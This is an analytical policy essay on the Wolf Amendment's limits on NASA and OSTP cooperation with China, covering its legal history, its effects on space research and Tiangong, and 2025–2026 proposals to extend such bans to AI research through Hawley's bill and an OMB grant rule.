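# The Wolf Amendment as a Precedent for Limits on US–China AI Cooperation

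## How Congress barred NASA from working with China, 1999–2011

The Wolf Amendment is a clause in US spending law that bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using federal money for bilateral work with China unless they certify to Congress that the work meets security and human rights conditions. OSTP advises the president on science and AI. The clause does not mention AI, but people arguing over AI research with China cite it because it has restricted one field of American science since 2011, long enough to ask what effects it has had, and because China has built its own space station, Tiangong, in that time.

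### The Cox Report

The law grew out of a dispute over commercial satellites. In the 1990s, American companies bought launches on Chinese rockets. Two of those launches failed, and the companies gave technical information to the accident investigation. According to Secure World Foundation's *Engaging with China on Space Activities*, a briefing for US policymakers, that information made China's satellite launchers and ballistic missiles more reliable, because the two share much of their engineering.

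A House select committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox investigated this and other matters, and Congress released its report in May 1999. The Cox Report, as it became known, alleged that Chinese intelligence had stolen design information on advanced thermonuclear weapons from US laboratories. It made a more guarded claim about satellites, that the information the manufacturers passed on could have helped China improve its intercontinental missiles.

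That caution did not last. In November 2011 Representative Dana Rohrabacher opened the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *Efforts to Transfer America's Leading Edge Science to China* by attributing China's progress in missiles and rockets directly to American corporations, naming Hughes and Loral. Two accident investigations can't support so broad a claim, but supporters of the ban had this version of the history in mind.

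Congress had already responded to the launch affair with strict export controls on everything to do with space. The Secure World Foundation judges that the controls did not impede China's program but did cost American companies a significant share of the world market. The foundation wants more engagement with China, so it is not a neutral source, but Rohrabacher's alarm at how far China had come by 2011 is at least consistent with its claim that the controls did not impede China's program.

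### Wolf's motives and his position

Frank Wolf, a Republican who represented northern Virginia from 1981 to 2015, campaigned for human rights. At the 2011 hearing he described a visit twenty years earlier to Beijing Prison Number 1, from which he had kept a pair of socks. About thirty Tiananmen Square demonstrators were making the socks there for export to the United States.

Wolf opposed space cooperation with China because, he argued, the People's Liberation Army runs the country's space program, and helping it would help an army that was spying on US agencies, companies and Congress. Two officials' trips to China then prompted him to legislate. In the fall of 2010 he learned from the press that NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, was about to spend a week there discussing cooperation. He also learned that OSTP's director, John Holdren, had spent 21 days there over three trips in one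 year. Wolf complained that Congress had heard very little about the agreements under discussion.

Russ Carnahan, the senior Democrat at the hearing, defended engagement by quoting Ronald Reagan, who had told Congress in 1983 that science and technology were essential to the relationship with China. Rohrabacher replied that he had worked on those statements, that Reagan had made the offer on the condition that China keep liberalizing, and that the Tiananmen crackdown had ended it.

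Wolf's mixed motives make it hard to judge whether the law worked. If the aim was to stop American know-how from reaching the Chinese military, the test is whether less of it got there. But Wolf also called the matter a moral one, and asked whether anybody would have run a bilateral program with Stalin. By that standard, the ban succeeded the day it took effect, regardless of what China built afterward.

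Many members of Congress disliked the idea of NASA working with China. In 2010, Representative John Culberson wrote to President Obama to oppose any contact between the two countries' human spaceflight programs without Congress's approval. His letter had no legal force, but Wolf chaired the House appropriations subcommittee that oversaw the budgets of NASA and OSTP, which gave him a way to turn the objection into law.

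Congress funds most federal agencies through appropriations laws, normally one set for each fiscal year. An appropriations rider is a policy condition that members attach to such a law. It governs only the money in that law and lapses unless Congress renews it the next time. A rider of this kind leaves the agency with no money for a particular activity but does not outlaw the activity itself. Riders appeal to subcommittee chairs because a president cannot veto one without vetoing the whole bill.

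Wolf put his provision into a 175-page bill that funded the government for the rest of fiscal 2011, and Obama signed it on April 15. Wolf later called the provision noncontroversial and noted that negotiators from both parties had agreed to it. That is weak evidence of support for the ban, since members were voting on whether to keep the government open.

### The text of 2011

The provision, section 1340 of the 2011 act, takes up two short paragraphs, which the Department of Justice's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) reproduces in full. It begins with money: "None of the funds made available by this division may be used". Then come the two bodies it binds, NASA and OSTP. David Kramer, reporting in Physics Today's *Holdren at odds with lawmaker over science policy contacts with China* (2011), could not tell why Wolf had stopped there, when the same subcommittee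 also oversaw the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department. The omission matters for any comparison with AI, because it left most federally funded research untouched. (The grant rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 would apply to all federal grants.)

Neither NASA nor the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) may "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" a bilateral contract, order, program or policy with China. The early verbs matter most in practice, because an agency that may not plan or design a joint project cannot hold the exploratory meetings from which joint projects come. *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*, a news report from October 2011, states that Wolf wanted Congress to authorize any cooperation, and any step leading to it, beforehand.

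The ban covers arrangements to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. The word "bilateral" appears twice, once as an adjective and once as an adverb, and the Justice Department read the phrase as covering only dealings that are both two-sided and in some sense cooperative. OSTP could therefore keep its seat on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. The committee is not collaborating with a Chinese buyer when it imposes security conditions, even if the two sides sign a contract.

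The second paragraph extends the limit to money for hosting "official Chinese visitors" at facilities that NASA owns or uses. In 2011, the only exception was for activities that a later act of Congress specifically authorized.

### Certification and other changes

Congress has since renewed the rider in spending laws and added an easier way for agencies to qualify for an exception. An agency may now go ahead with an activity if it certifies that the activity will "pose no risk" that China, or a Chinese-owned company, will obtain information or technology "with national security or economic security implications". It must also certify that the activity will not involve "knowing interactions" with officials whom the United States has determined to have been directly involved in human rights violations. This wording appears in an amendment to a NASA bill that the House Science Committee has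 published, and in H.R. 4360, which Representative Daniel Webster introduced in July 2025 to make the same ban a separate law.

The agency must consult the FBI before it certifies an activity. According to congress.wiki's (2025) summary of Webster's bill, it must then send the certification to the relevant committees of Congress and to the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, with a statement of purpose and an agenda. The Secure World Foundation describes the same notice period in the rider. Congress also added a third body to those the rider restricts, the National Space Council, which coordinates space policy in the White House.

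The agency almost certainly issues the certification, although the Secure World Foundation says the FBI does. In both the committee amendment and congress.wiki's text of the Webster bill, the agency certifies "after consultation with" the FBI, and NASA described itself as the certifying body when it explained an exception it used in 2019. If the agency does certify, the FBI has no formal veto, but an administrator would be reluctant to certify over its objection.

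The "no risk" condition is harder to meet than the human rights condition, especially because it also covers risks to economic security. The human rights condition applies only to officials about whom the US government has already made a human rights finding, and only if the agency knows it is dealing with them. Wolf had objected to the Chinese government as a whole, but the certification test reflects that objection only in its check on individual officials.

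A milder provision, Section 532 of the spending law Congress enacted in January 2026 (Public Law 119-74), covers more of the government. It requires the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation to report every quarter on "any official travel to China by any employee" and its purpose, but does not prohibit the travel. Marcia Smith reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026) that Congress had passed a stopgap to fund the government through December 11, 2026. Stopgaps ordinarily carry forward the previous year's conditions, so the rider presumably runs to that date and then needs renewing. Some members would rather not depend on renewal. As introduced, the NASA reauthorization bill before Congress in 2026 has its own section restricting federal funds for space and scientific activities involving China.

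### What the ban leaves alone

The rider does not cover multilateral work, in which a third country takes part, or privately funded work. For example, it does not prevent a physicist on a foundation grant from working with a laboratory in Beijing, though export controls may still apply. Because the rider concerns institutions, a researcher's citizenship is irrelevant.

Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* is the most useful document for people who have to apply these distinctions. Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Under its guidance, a Chinese citizen employed at Caltech may work on a NASA project, but an American citizen with a post at a Chinese state institution falls under the restriction. Caltech goes further with its own staff and forbids them to hold any Chinese affiliation, including roles such as science advisor.

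A co-investigator with posts at both a Chinese and a non-Chinese university may join a NASA proposal under the non-Chinese affiliation. Yet a visiting researcher at a US university on a J-1 exchange visa who keeps a faculty job in China may not work on any NASA project.

NASA staff may write a paper with Chinese colleagues as part of their official duties if at least one co-author belongs to an institution in a third country. Adding a second American university does not meet this condition, because the collaboration still involves only two countries. Staff may invite a scientist from a Chinese state laboratory to speak at a multilateral conference that NASA partly funds, provided the venue is not a NASA facility. They may not then meet with that scientist unless someone from a third country is present, because the guidance forbids bilateral meetings. They may download public Chinese data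 but may not agree to terms for access to it, either in writing or orally. They may not lend materials, but they may buy off-the-shelf goods, since such purchases involve no joint work.

The ban also applies when the Chinese side pays its own costs. NASA's grant wording, which Wichita State University quotes to its researchers, covers bilateral involvement "at any subrecipient level," even when no funds are exchanged.

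The rule depends little on what the research is about. A paper on distant galaxies by one author in Pasadena and one in Beijing is prohibited, but the same paper is acceptable if a colleague from Toronto joins them. The sensitivity of the research matters only at the certification stage, which most academics will never reach. The rule's main virtue is probably that it is easy to administer. It is a crude filter for dangerous knowledge, since it blocks harmless work and can let dangerous work through.

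### The first test: Holdren's meetings in May 2011

The rider had none of its later exceptions when OSTP came into conflict with it, three weeks after Obama signed it. Cutting OSTP off from China was awkward because it was the designated US agent for coordinating cooperation under a science and technology agreement that the two countries had signed in 1979 and extended as recently as January 2011.

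On May 4 Wolf's subcommittee questioned Holdren for nearly three hours, a long time for an office requesting $6.7 million, and much of the questioning was about China. Two days later Holdren and China's science minister, Wan Gang, co-chaired a dialogue on innovation policy in Washington, where the American side hoped to persuade China to drop discriminatory procurement and intellectual property rules. OSTP gave a dinner for the Chinese guests on May 8. On May 9 and 10 Holdren spoke about climate science and other subjects at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a much larger meeting that the Treasury and State Departments had convened. OSTP put its total cost for the two dialogues at about $3,500, including the dinner and the time of nine staff.

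Holdren did not deny that the ban's wording covered the activities, but he argued that it could not apply to them because the president alone conducts diplomacy and chooses who conducts it for him. Wolf called the meetings a "blatant disregard for the law." On May 11, he asked for a ruling from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

On September 19, the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, set out the administration's position in an opinion. The office argued that the president alone decides the timing, scope and aims of talks with foreign governments and chooses the negotiators. Its lawyers accepted that Congress may attach conditions to funding, but said it may not use them to control a power that it could not control directly. They concluded that meetings with Chinese officials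 about policy and possible joint work are diplomacy, so the rider could not block them or the support they require. They defined that support broadly, to include staff preparation, travel, translation, room hire, meals and small gifts.

They objected to the clause only as it applied to diplomacy, however, and left the rest of the ban in place. Congress could still forbid OSTP to carry out an agreement once diplomats had made it. Their example was a conference at which American businesses work out how to meet energy efficiency targets. Even if the targets came from an agreement with China, running the conference would not be diplomacy, and Congress could refuse to pay for it. Follow-up work after a meeting could count as diplomacy or not, depending on whether it fed into further talks. The opinion roughly distinguishes negotiating with China from carrying out what was agreed. It covered only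 OSTP, and nobody had asked about NASA.

GAO's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011), decision B-321982 of October 11, reached the opposite conclusion with a much shorter argument. GAO reasoned that the text was clear, and that OSTP had spent appropriated money on bilateral dealings with China and could cite no later law that allowed it. OSTP had therefore also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available, because Congress had made no money available for this purpose. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, GAO's testimony to the November hearing, explained why the constitutional argument had made no difference. GAO does not rule on whether statutes are constitutional. It presumes that they are and applies them as written until a court says otherwise.

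Wolf wrongly told the hearing that GAO had rebutted the Justice Department. GAO decided only whether OSTP had violated the wording of the rider, which OSTP more or less conceded. It declined to decide whether that wording could bind the president's chosen negotiator. The only opinion on that question came from the president's own lawyers, who relied heavily on their office's earlier opinions and on presidents' past objections to similar laws. GAO knew of no court that had considered the provision.

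In October Wolf asked the attorney general to hold Holdren "to full account", SpaceNews reported. The attorney general's own department had told Holdren he could go ahead. At the November hearing Rohrabacher said that OSTP had filed the violation report that the Antideficiency Act requires. Holdren stood by the legal advice, and The Washington Times (2011) quoted him as saying he had sought it "because of the importance of OSTP's role in diplomatic relations with China". Earlier in the year he had said that OSTP would obey the ban except where it intruded on diplomacy, and would decide case by case. He declined to give an example of something the ban would stop.

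Wolf could also act against OSTP through its budget, which did not require a legal ruling. In July, before either opinion appeared, the House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that gave OSTP $3 million for the coming year, down from $6.6 million the year before. The proposed cut was about a thousand times what the meetings had cost. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* quotes the subcommittee's explanation that OSTP's conduct showed "a lack of respect for the policy and oversight roles of the Congress".

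## What the ban did, and whether it led to China's space station, 2011–2026

Holdren's dispute with Congress was about talks between governments. At NASA, the rider affected more routine matters, such as who could enter a building or answer an email, and managers at first applied it more strictly than Wolf wanted.

### Contacts under the ban

In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center refused to admit Chinese scientists to a conference on Kepler, the agency's space telescope used to find planets. Charles Bolden, who ran NASA from 2009 to 2017, later conceded at an anniversary event that "we overreacted" (Secure World Foundation, *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*, transcript, 2021). As Bolden remembered it, Wolf told NASA that the scientists could come if the agency vetted them and spent no money on getting them there. NASA reread the rule and dropped the exclusion.

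The same caution affected people with no research to share. Also in 2013, the National Committee on US–China Relations, a nonprofit that runs exchanges, planned a Houston forum for young leaders from both countries. Its organizer, Jon Lowet, worked with NASA for a couple of months to arrange a special visit to the Johnson Space Center. NASA canceled the visit about a week before 40 people were due to fly in. They could still come as tourists, because nobody checks tourists' citizenship.

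NASA still had some dealings with China, mostly small ones. When China was preparing Chang'e-3, its first lunar lander with a rover, NASA briefed Congress and then supplied data to help choose the landing site. Scientists from the two countries studied Himalayan glaciers together under a multilateral program. NASA also spent years on an agreement about air traffic management.

In 2019 NASA coordinated with the Chinese government over plans for its Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter to take high-resolution images of the site where Chang'e-4 had landed on the far side of the Moon that January. According to SpaceNews, NASA policy adviser Patrick Besha told a panel that the two sides had made no formal agreement but had stayed within the rider's guidelines. He called the result "reasonably successful" and said the coordination covered that one mission.

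Scott Pace, who ran the staff of the National Space Council from 2017 to 2020, described a less successful case to the 2021 panel. Chinese scientists had agreed to warn NASA before one of their spacecraft crashed into the Moon, so that the same orbiter could observe the plume, but the spacecraft crashed without warning. Pace concluded that the scientists had promised something their superiors would not approve, a problem that repealing the Wolf Amendment would not fix.

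NASA needs certification even when China is the one sharing material. In *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (2025), a written debate by Hart, Cheng and Weeden, the former space executive Dan Hart complains that NASA had to certify to Congress that letting American scientists study Chinese Moon rocks would not threaten national security. The certification must have concerned the 1,731 grams that Chang'e-5 brought back in 2020, not the Chang'e-6 samples Hart mentions, because the article he cites dates from December 2023 and Chang'e-6 did not fly until May 2024. Since each certification describes a particular activity, NASA would presumably need another one for the Chang'e-6 samples.

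Most US–China contact about space safety does not go through NASA. The US Space Force tracks objects in orbit and warns China when something may pass close to Tiangong. It can do this because the Wolf Amendment does not apply to the military.

Rescue is harder to arrange without direct coordination between Washington and Beijing. In early November 2025, China postponed the return of three astronauts from Tiangong because debris had apparently struck their capsule, Shenzhou-20. They came home on November 14 in the capsule that had just delivered their replacements, which left the new crew with only the damaged one until China launched an empty capsule ten days later. The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* describes online calls for SpaceX to fetch the astronauts and explains that this was unlikely because the American and Chinese capsules have different docking mechanisms,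 and any technical fix would have needed the two governments to coordinate, probably through NASA. On his 2010 trip to China, Bolden had brought plans for an international docking standard, hoping Chinese engineers would adopt it.

The rider's 30-day notice period would also have been an obstacle, since this emergency lasted about three weeks. But there is no sign that China wanted help, and it solved the problem on its own.

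### Why so few people asked for exceptions

NASA has issued fewer than 50 certifications since the rider began, according to *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, a May 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China. They cover conferences and meetings as well as research, and average about three a year over fifteen years, for an agency that works with most of the world's space programs.

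Mike Gold, who chaired a federal advisory committee on commercial space, argued in 2019 that the Wolf Amendment was not really a ban, because an agency could satisfy it with "two commonsense steps", a security check and a notice to Congress. Brian Weeden, then at the Secure World Foundation, agreed that the text did not prohibit cooperation with China but said that "the effect of it has been to prohibit it".

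Weeden was probably right, given the incentives. A manager who wants an exception must use senior staff time to meet the "no risk" condition, and the notice then goes to the committees that set NASA's budget. Hart argues that this invites members of Congress to make a political issue of even a small project. OSTP had already lost much of its budget after Holdren's meetings. Officials can avoid these risks by not asking for an exception, and nobody counts the projects they never propose as a result.

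Some staff apparently never got as far as proposing joint work. In a comment during the 2021 event, Greg Schuster wrote that he had been told at NASA's Langley center not even to answer email from Chinese addresses, and that much joint work in Earth science had never started as a result. Pace replied that a federal employee should be wary of such email anyway.

Other parts of the government were also reluctant. Bolden said the State Department delayed visas, so some Chinese visitors missed meetings that Congress had already cleared. Pace doubted that there had ever been a "large backlog of wonderful projects" waiting for the law to change. We therefore can't infer from the low number of certifications how much cooperation the rider itself prevented.

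Since 2000 Congress has also barred the Defense Department from contacts that would give the Chinese military "inappropriate exposure" in 12 areas, including nuclear and space operations. Kevin Pollpeter, who studies China's space program at the research organization CNA, pointed out that the Pentagon had still kept up high-level talks, ship visits and disaster relief exercises with China. The Pentagon's rule lists what is forbidden, while NASA's forbids all bilateral activity unless someone obtains an exception. That difference may explain why American officers kept meeting their Chinese counterparts while NASA turned away a tour group, though the Pentagon also had a stronger reason to keep talking.

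The ban seems to have inhibited university researchers much less than NASA's own staff. The Select Committee searched publications since 2015 and found hundreds that acknowledged NASA support and appeared to involve only American and Chinese institutions. There were far fewer certifications than papers, which the committee takes as evidence of lax enforcement. If the committee is right, the ban discouraged official contacts, which Congress could already watch, much more than the laboratory work through which know-how might actually pass.

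### The dates of China's space station

Critics of the ban often say it led China to build its Tiangong space station. Hung opposes excluding China but largely rejects that claim in a 2022 law article, *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?* Most of the dates below come from that article. The 1992 date comes from Dean Cheng, a China analyst who argued against Hart in the written debate, and Bolden is the source for the 2010 visit.

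| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 21, 1992 | China formally begins Project 921, its crewed space program, with a station as the third stage |
| 2003 | China puts its first astronaut in orbit |
| October 2007 | A vice minister of science says China hopes to join the International Space Station |
| Fall 2010 | Bolden's delegation goes inside Tiangong-1, a small test station, while China is still working on it |
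| April 15, 2011 | The Wolf Amendment becomes law |
| September 2011 | China launches Tiangong-1 |
| September 2016 | China launches a second test station, Tiangong-2 |
| April 29, 2021 | China launches the core module of the permanent station |
| 2022 | Two more modules complete it |

Sources disagree about two of these dates. Cheng also says that Project 921 began in January 1992, before its formal start. Hung's abstract puts the permanent station's launch in June 2021, but that is when the first crew arrived. Neither discrepancy affects the argument about whether the ban led to the station.

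### Whether the ban caused it

China had been planning a space station for almost nineteen years when Congress passed the ban, and Bolden had already stood inside the first one, so the ban did not start the program. At the 2021 event, Makena Young of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that China "began to develop and test" its own stations because it had no way to contribute to the international one. She may have meant the longer history of exclusion, but the plan predated that too, since China decided to build a station in 1992, fifteen years before its 2007 request. Pollpeter said his research showed that China made the 1992 decision to compete with the United States and prove that it was a major space power.

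It is harder to say whether the ban made China build faster. Hung argues that the rider could not have sped things up much before Tiangong-1 launched, because the launch came only five months later. That is convincing, but it doesn't address the ten years before the permanent station. Bolden's testimony covers that period better. He had heard China's plans in 2010, and eleven years later he thought the Chinese were keeping to the pace they had set then: "They're just doing everything they said they were going to do." His view is more credible because he opposed the ban and so had reason to say that it had backfired by spurring them on.

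There is little evidence that the ban sped up China's space program. The Space Review's *Tame the wolf, release the panda*, a February 2026 case for repeal, asserts that the restrictions accelerated China's independent development, but cites only a 2019 essay by Young. Cheng quotes the same essay as his example of the argument he is attacking. Hart says more cautiously that exclusion "strengthened China's resolve". None of them points to a Chinese budget or schedule that changed because of the ban. Hung accepts that humiliation may have contributed, but thinks China's existing plans determined the pace.

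There is more evidence for the claim that the ban removed an alternative. The Obama administration wanted Chinese astronauts to visit the International Space Station, and Bolden took NASA's head of human spaceflight to China partly to judge whether the Chinese could get there in their own capsules. They concluded that the capsule was much like Russia's Soyuz and that NASA could work with it. Officials then drafted an agreement modeled on the one that had brought Russia into the station program. They kept working on it until Obama left office, and several times thought they were close.

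Even so, Bolden said the plan was only to let China take part in research on the International Space Station, without becoming a full partner. It seems unlikely that China, which had wanted its own station since 1992, would have given it up for that. Pace recalled Chinese officials bluntly telling the Americans that China did not need them, although the two countries could do great things together.

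China also had little chance of joining the International Space Station before 2011. It had asked to join three and a half years before the rider passed. Hung writes that the European Space Agency approved the request in 2010 and that the United States rejected it by passing the rider, but the rider does not mention the station. During those years, China's 2007 anti-satellite weapon test was still straining relations, and members of Congress such as Culberson opposed any contact over human spaceflight. Bolden added that some National Security Council staff also viewed China unfavorably. He never asked Congress to approve human spaceflight with China under the exception, so nobody knows whether it would have agreed.

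Even without the ban, China would probably have had its own station by the early 2020s. A few Chinese astronauts might also have visited the American-led International Space Station, and the two countries might have had compatible docking equipment when Shenzhou-20 was damaged.

### The argument over repeal

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, published a written debate between Hart and Cheng in July 2025, and the two debated again in person at George Washington University that November. They agree that no American policy could have kept China from becoming a space power, so Tiangong is poor evidence for or against the ban.

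Cheng's best argument is the one Wolf made in 2011, that cooperating with China in space means cooperating with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He adds that the officer who leads the crewed program also heads the army's equipment department, and he wants advocates of cooperation to explain how NASA would keep its systems and data secure. Bolden favors engagement but agrees that it means working with the PLA. The air traffic agreement stalled until someone from Boeing told him which PLA Air Force general to bring in, and then China signed it.

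Cheng and Pace also argue that cooperation in space follows good relations rather than creating them. Russia joined the International Space Station after the Soviet Union collapsed. At the November debate, Cheng said of the 1975 docking of American and Soviet capsules that "Apollo-Soyuz was a product of détente." Hart answers that the two countries negotiated it in the middle of a dangerous Cold War and that the docking was worth having anyway. The history supports Cheng on the order of events, but small technical contacts can be useful without transforming a relationship. Hart's best example is an astronaut in distress whose rescuer, from the other country, has no matching oxygen connector and does not know the right pressure.

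Hart makes the stronger argument on technology transfer. He says that export controls already cover nearly every space technology, and that the rider restricts NASA while American companies trade with China on a vast scale. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that he named Apple, Tesla and Nvidia at the live debate. Cheng replies that the rider fits into a wider effort to limit China's access to American knowledge, but neither man identifies a transfer that the rider prevented.

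Defenders also see cooperation as something to trade. Pace said he would have Chinese astronauts on the station "tomorrow" if Xi Jinping accepted Taiwan's independence. That is a lot to ask for something Chinese officials said they did not need, and withholding it has not visibly improved human rights in China. Hart would ask for much less. He thinks repealing the ban unilaterally would look like a concession, so he wants Beijing to agree first to small projects, such as rescue arrangements and shared data, and Congress to repeal the ban afterward.

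Critics say that the ban has left the United States knowing less about China's program. Marco Aliberti of the European Space Policy Institute told the 2021 panel that without regular contact, American analysts have to assume the worst about what China intends. Cheng doubts that contact would help, because he considers China's program the most secretive in the world and even its budget is unknown. But Bolden's delegation spent a week touring Chinese facilities, including the launch site in the Gobi Desert, and reported "open access to everything that they had". The hosts could choose what to show, but the delegation still saw more than NASA has seen since. The ban prevented the return visit that Obama and President Hu Jintao had agreed on.

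Critics argue that the ban also fed resentment in China. *Tame the wolf, release the panda* argues that China's space program is mainly about prestige, so Beijing sees the ban as a refusal to recognize its status, and nationalists use it as proof that the West will not accept China's rise. Aliberti thinks it has made younger Chinese scientists more resentful. This is plausible, but neither source measures the effect. Pollpeter noted that the Communist Party already presents human spaceflight to the public as proof of the advantages of socialism, and Chinese nationalists would have had plenty of other material without the ban.

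Bolden concluded that the ban had failed both to change China's conduct on human rights and to slow its space program. He said it had barely limited NASA outside human spaceflight, and he suggested renegotiating it with Congress. Pace objected to judging the ban by its results, because Wolf had argued for it on moral grounds.

Congress shows little interest in repealing or renegotiating the ban. Payload reported that the leaders of the space committees in both chambers support it. Robert Sutter, a China specialist at George Washington University, thought President Trump could change this if he wanted space cooperation as part of a trade deal.

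### Calls for stricter enforcement in 2026

In 2026, members of Congress have pressed for tougher enforcement. In February Grassley and Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the Senate Judiciary Committee and the House Select Committee on China, wrote to NASA about a paper that acknowledged NASA funding and listed only Stanford and Chinese co-authors. In May the Select Committee released a report recommending that NASA's inspector general and the Justice Department set up a joint task force, and that NASA bar universities that repeatedly break the rule from further funding. Wolf, who had once told NASA that it was being too strict, wrote the foreword and called for criminal as well as civil penalties. A June editorial in the Washington Examiner, *Stop letting China exploit NASA research*, also called for tougher enforcement.

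The committee has at least one solid case. In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled allegations that it had caused NASA to break the ban by not disclosing a professor's ties to the Chinese government, including a job at a Chinese university. The hundreds of papers are weaker evidence. The committee's search returned more than 2,000 publications, but some had only used NASA's public data, and the committee says the rest need investigation.

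The law firm Ropes & Gray found gaps in the committee's reasoning in *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026). For example, if a researcher does NASA-funded work in the United States and then takes a job in China before the paper comes out, the paper will list a Chinese affiliation even if nobody collaborated with China. The firm also notes that NASA began to count Chinese universities as "China" in its guidebook only in 2021, and that the wording of the law does not directly support this reading. The committee calls NASA's guidance clear but also asks NASA to clarify several gray areas.

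NASA has already responded by setting up a research security office, a step the committee praised. Universities are passing the pressure on to their staff. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* warns that NASA will withhold further funds from any project that still involves people affiliated with China. That advice appears under a question about what to do if "a Chinese national" is on a project, although the ban depends on a researcher's institution, not citizenship.

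## Proposals to extend the ban to AI and other research, 2025–2026

Tougher enforcement at NASA would not affect most American research with China, because the Wolf Amendment applies to so few agencies. Since January 2025, a senator, a House committee chairman and the White House have each proposed bans that would reach much further, though the senator's would cover only AI.

### Hawley's AI bill

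Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) on January 29, 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an openly available model that matched OpenAI's o1, and American technology shares had fallen sharply. The bill would bar any "United States person" from intentionally conducting AI research or development in China, or anywhere else with a Chinese "entity of concern". It would also forbid passing information about AI research directly to such an entity, and apparently taking it directly from one.

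"Entity of concern" covers the Chinese government, the Communist Party, the army, and every university, laboratory and company organized under Chinese law. Hong Kong and Macau count as China. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, universities, companies and anything they control. The definition of AI is even broader. It includes any "software, or process that uses computation" to make decisions, collect data or interact with people, which would cover a spreadsheet.

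A university or company that broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual one of up to $1 million. Violators would also forfeit their federal licenses, contracts and grants, and could not get federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for triple damages. Hawley placed the ban in the criminal code, but its penalties do not include prison. The bill would make violations "aggravated felonies" under immigration law, for which the government can deport noncitizens, even permanent residents. Separate sections would ban importing AI technology from China, exporting it to China, and investing in Chinese AI companies that help the military, build surveillance tools or are implicated in human rights abuses.

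Hawley's proposed research ban has no exceptions and would apply to scientists directly, regardless of who funded the work or who else took part. The Wolf Amendment only limits what a few agencies may spend, so a scientist can avoid it by finding private money or a partner in a third country.

Hawley argued that dollars and data flowing into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States". He did not cite the Wolf Amendment in the bill or in his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). Any link between the amendment and the bill is therefore an inference from their similar aims.

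In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue that the bill would stifle American AI. Their best evidence is that PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and NumPy, which handles much of the underlying mathematics, both contain code from engineers at Chinese institutions. It is hard to see how an American company could use them and be sure it was not importing Chinese AI technology. An American researcher who posted code publicly might also commit an illegal export as soon as someone in China downloaded it. Gupta and Reddie also doubt that the Justice and Commerce Departments have enough staff to enforce such restrictions.

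The paper is less convincing on joint research. It reports that 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while only 10 percent of Chinese papers have an American one, and suggests that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than Chinese researchers seek out American ones. The figures don't support this, because each joint paper counts once for each country, and the percentages differ only because China publishes nearly twice as many papers. They do show that a ban would cut off a larger share of American research than of Chinese research.

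They also write that companies now turn basic AI research into products within days, so controls on applied AI would end basic research too. This point helps Hawley's case, because if results travel that fast, those from a joint paper on basic AI could also be used in a Chinese product, or by the Chinese army, within days. The usual reason for leaving basic research alone, its distance from practical use, is weaker in AI than in astronomy.

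Gupta and Reddie thought Congress was unlikely to pass the bill without heavy changes. As of July 2026, it had no cosponsors, and the Senate had not acted on it since Hawley introduced it, according to the American Institute of Physics tracking page *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

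### The proposed OMB grant rule

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has come much closer to widening the ban. On May 29, 2026, OMB and 41 grantmaking agencies published *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposal to rewrite the conditions on federal grants. Most of the proposal does not concern China. It would, for example, have senior political appointees review grants before agencies award them, and let agencies end many grants at their discretion. It would also stop agencies, with some exceptions, from making awards directly to foreign entities, and have them prioritize domestic research. The ban on foreign collaboration is in one short section, 200.220.

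Under that section, recipients of federal award money, whether they receive it directly or through another recipient, could not spend it on any joint work, bilateral or multilateral, with a covered foreign country or entity. The ban would also cover travel and indirect costs, the part of a grant that helps pay for buildings and administration.

A covered country is one that US law designates as a foreign adversary or a "country of particular concern", or that faces sanctions or restrictions related to national security, defense or intelligence. The law firm Debevoise lists China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and North Korea as examples in *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). Covered entities include anything such a country owns or controls, anything affiliated with its military or intelligence services, and organizations on certain federal lists. China's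 state universities would presumably count as controlled entities.

An agency could make an exception if a federal statute expressly authorized the work, or if the agency's head or a designee determined that the work "does not pose a risk to national security" and is in the national interest. Researchers could still collaborate using non-federal money.

In the preamble, OMB names the Wolf Amendment as the most notable law of this kind. It acknowledges that the amendment binds only certain agencies, but argues that a uniform standard would reduce the risk to national security across the government. It adds that Congress has already found such a risk "in the case of some agencies". OMB also wants the ban to cover indirect costs so that nobody can evade it through accounting.

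That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Congress has renewed the rider for fifteen years and added only the National Space Council to the bodies it binds, which suggests that members were content to leave other agencies out. OMB does not explain why it would ban multilateral work when the law it cites as its main example does not. OMB also offers no evidence about what the rider achieved at NASA.

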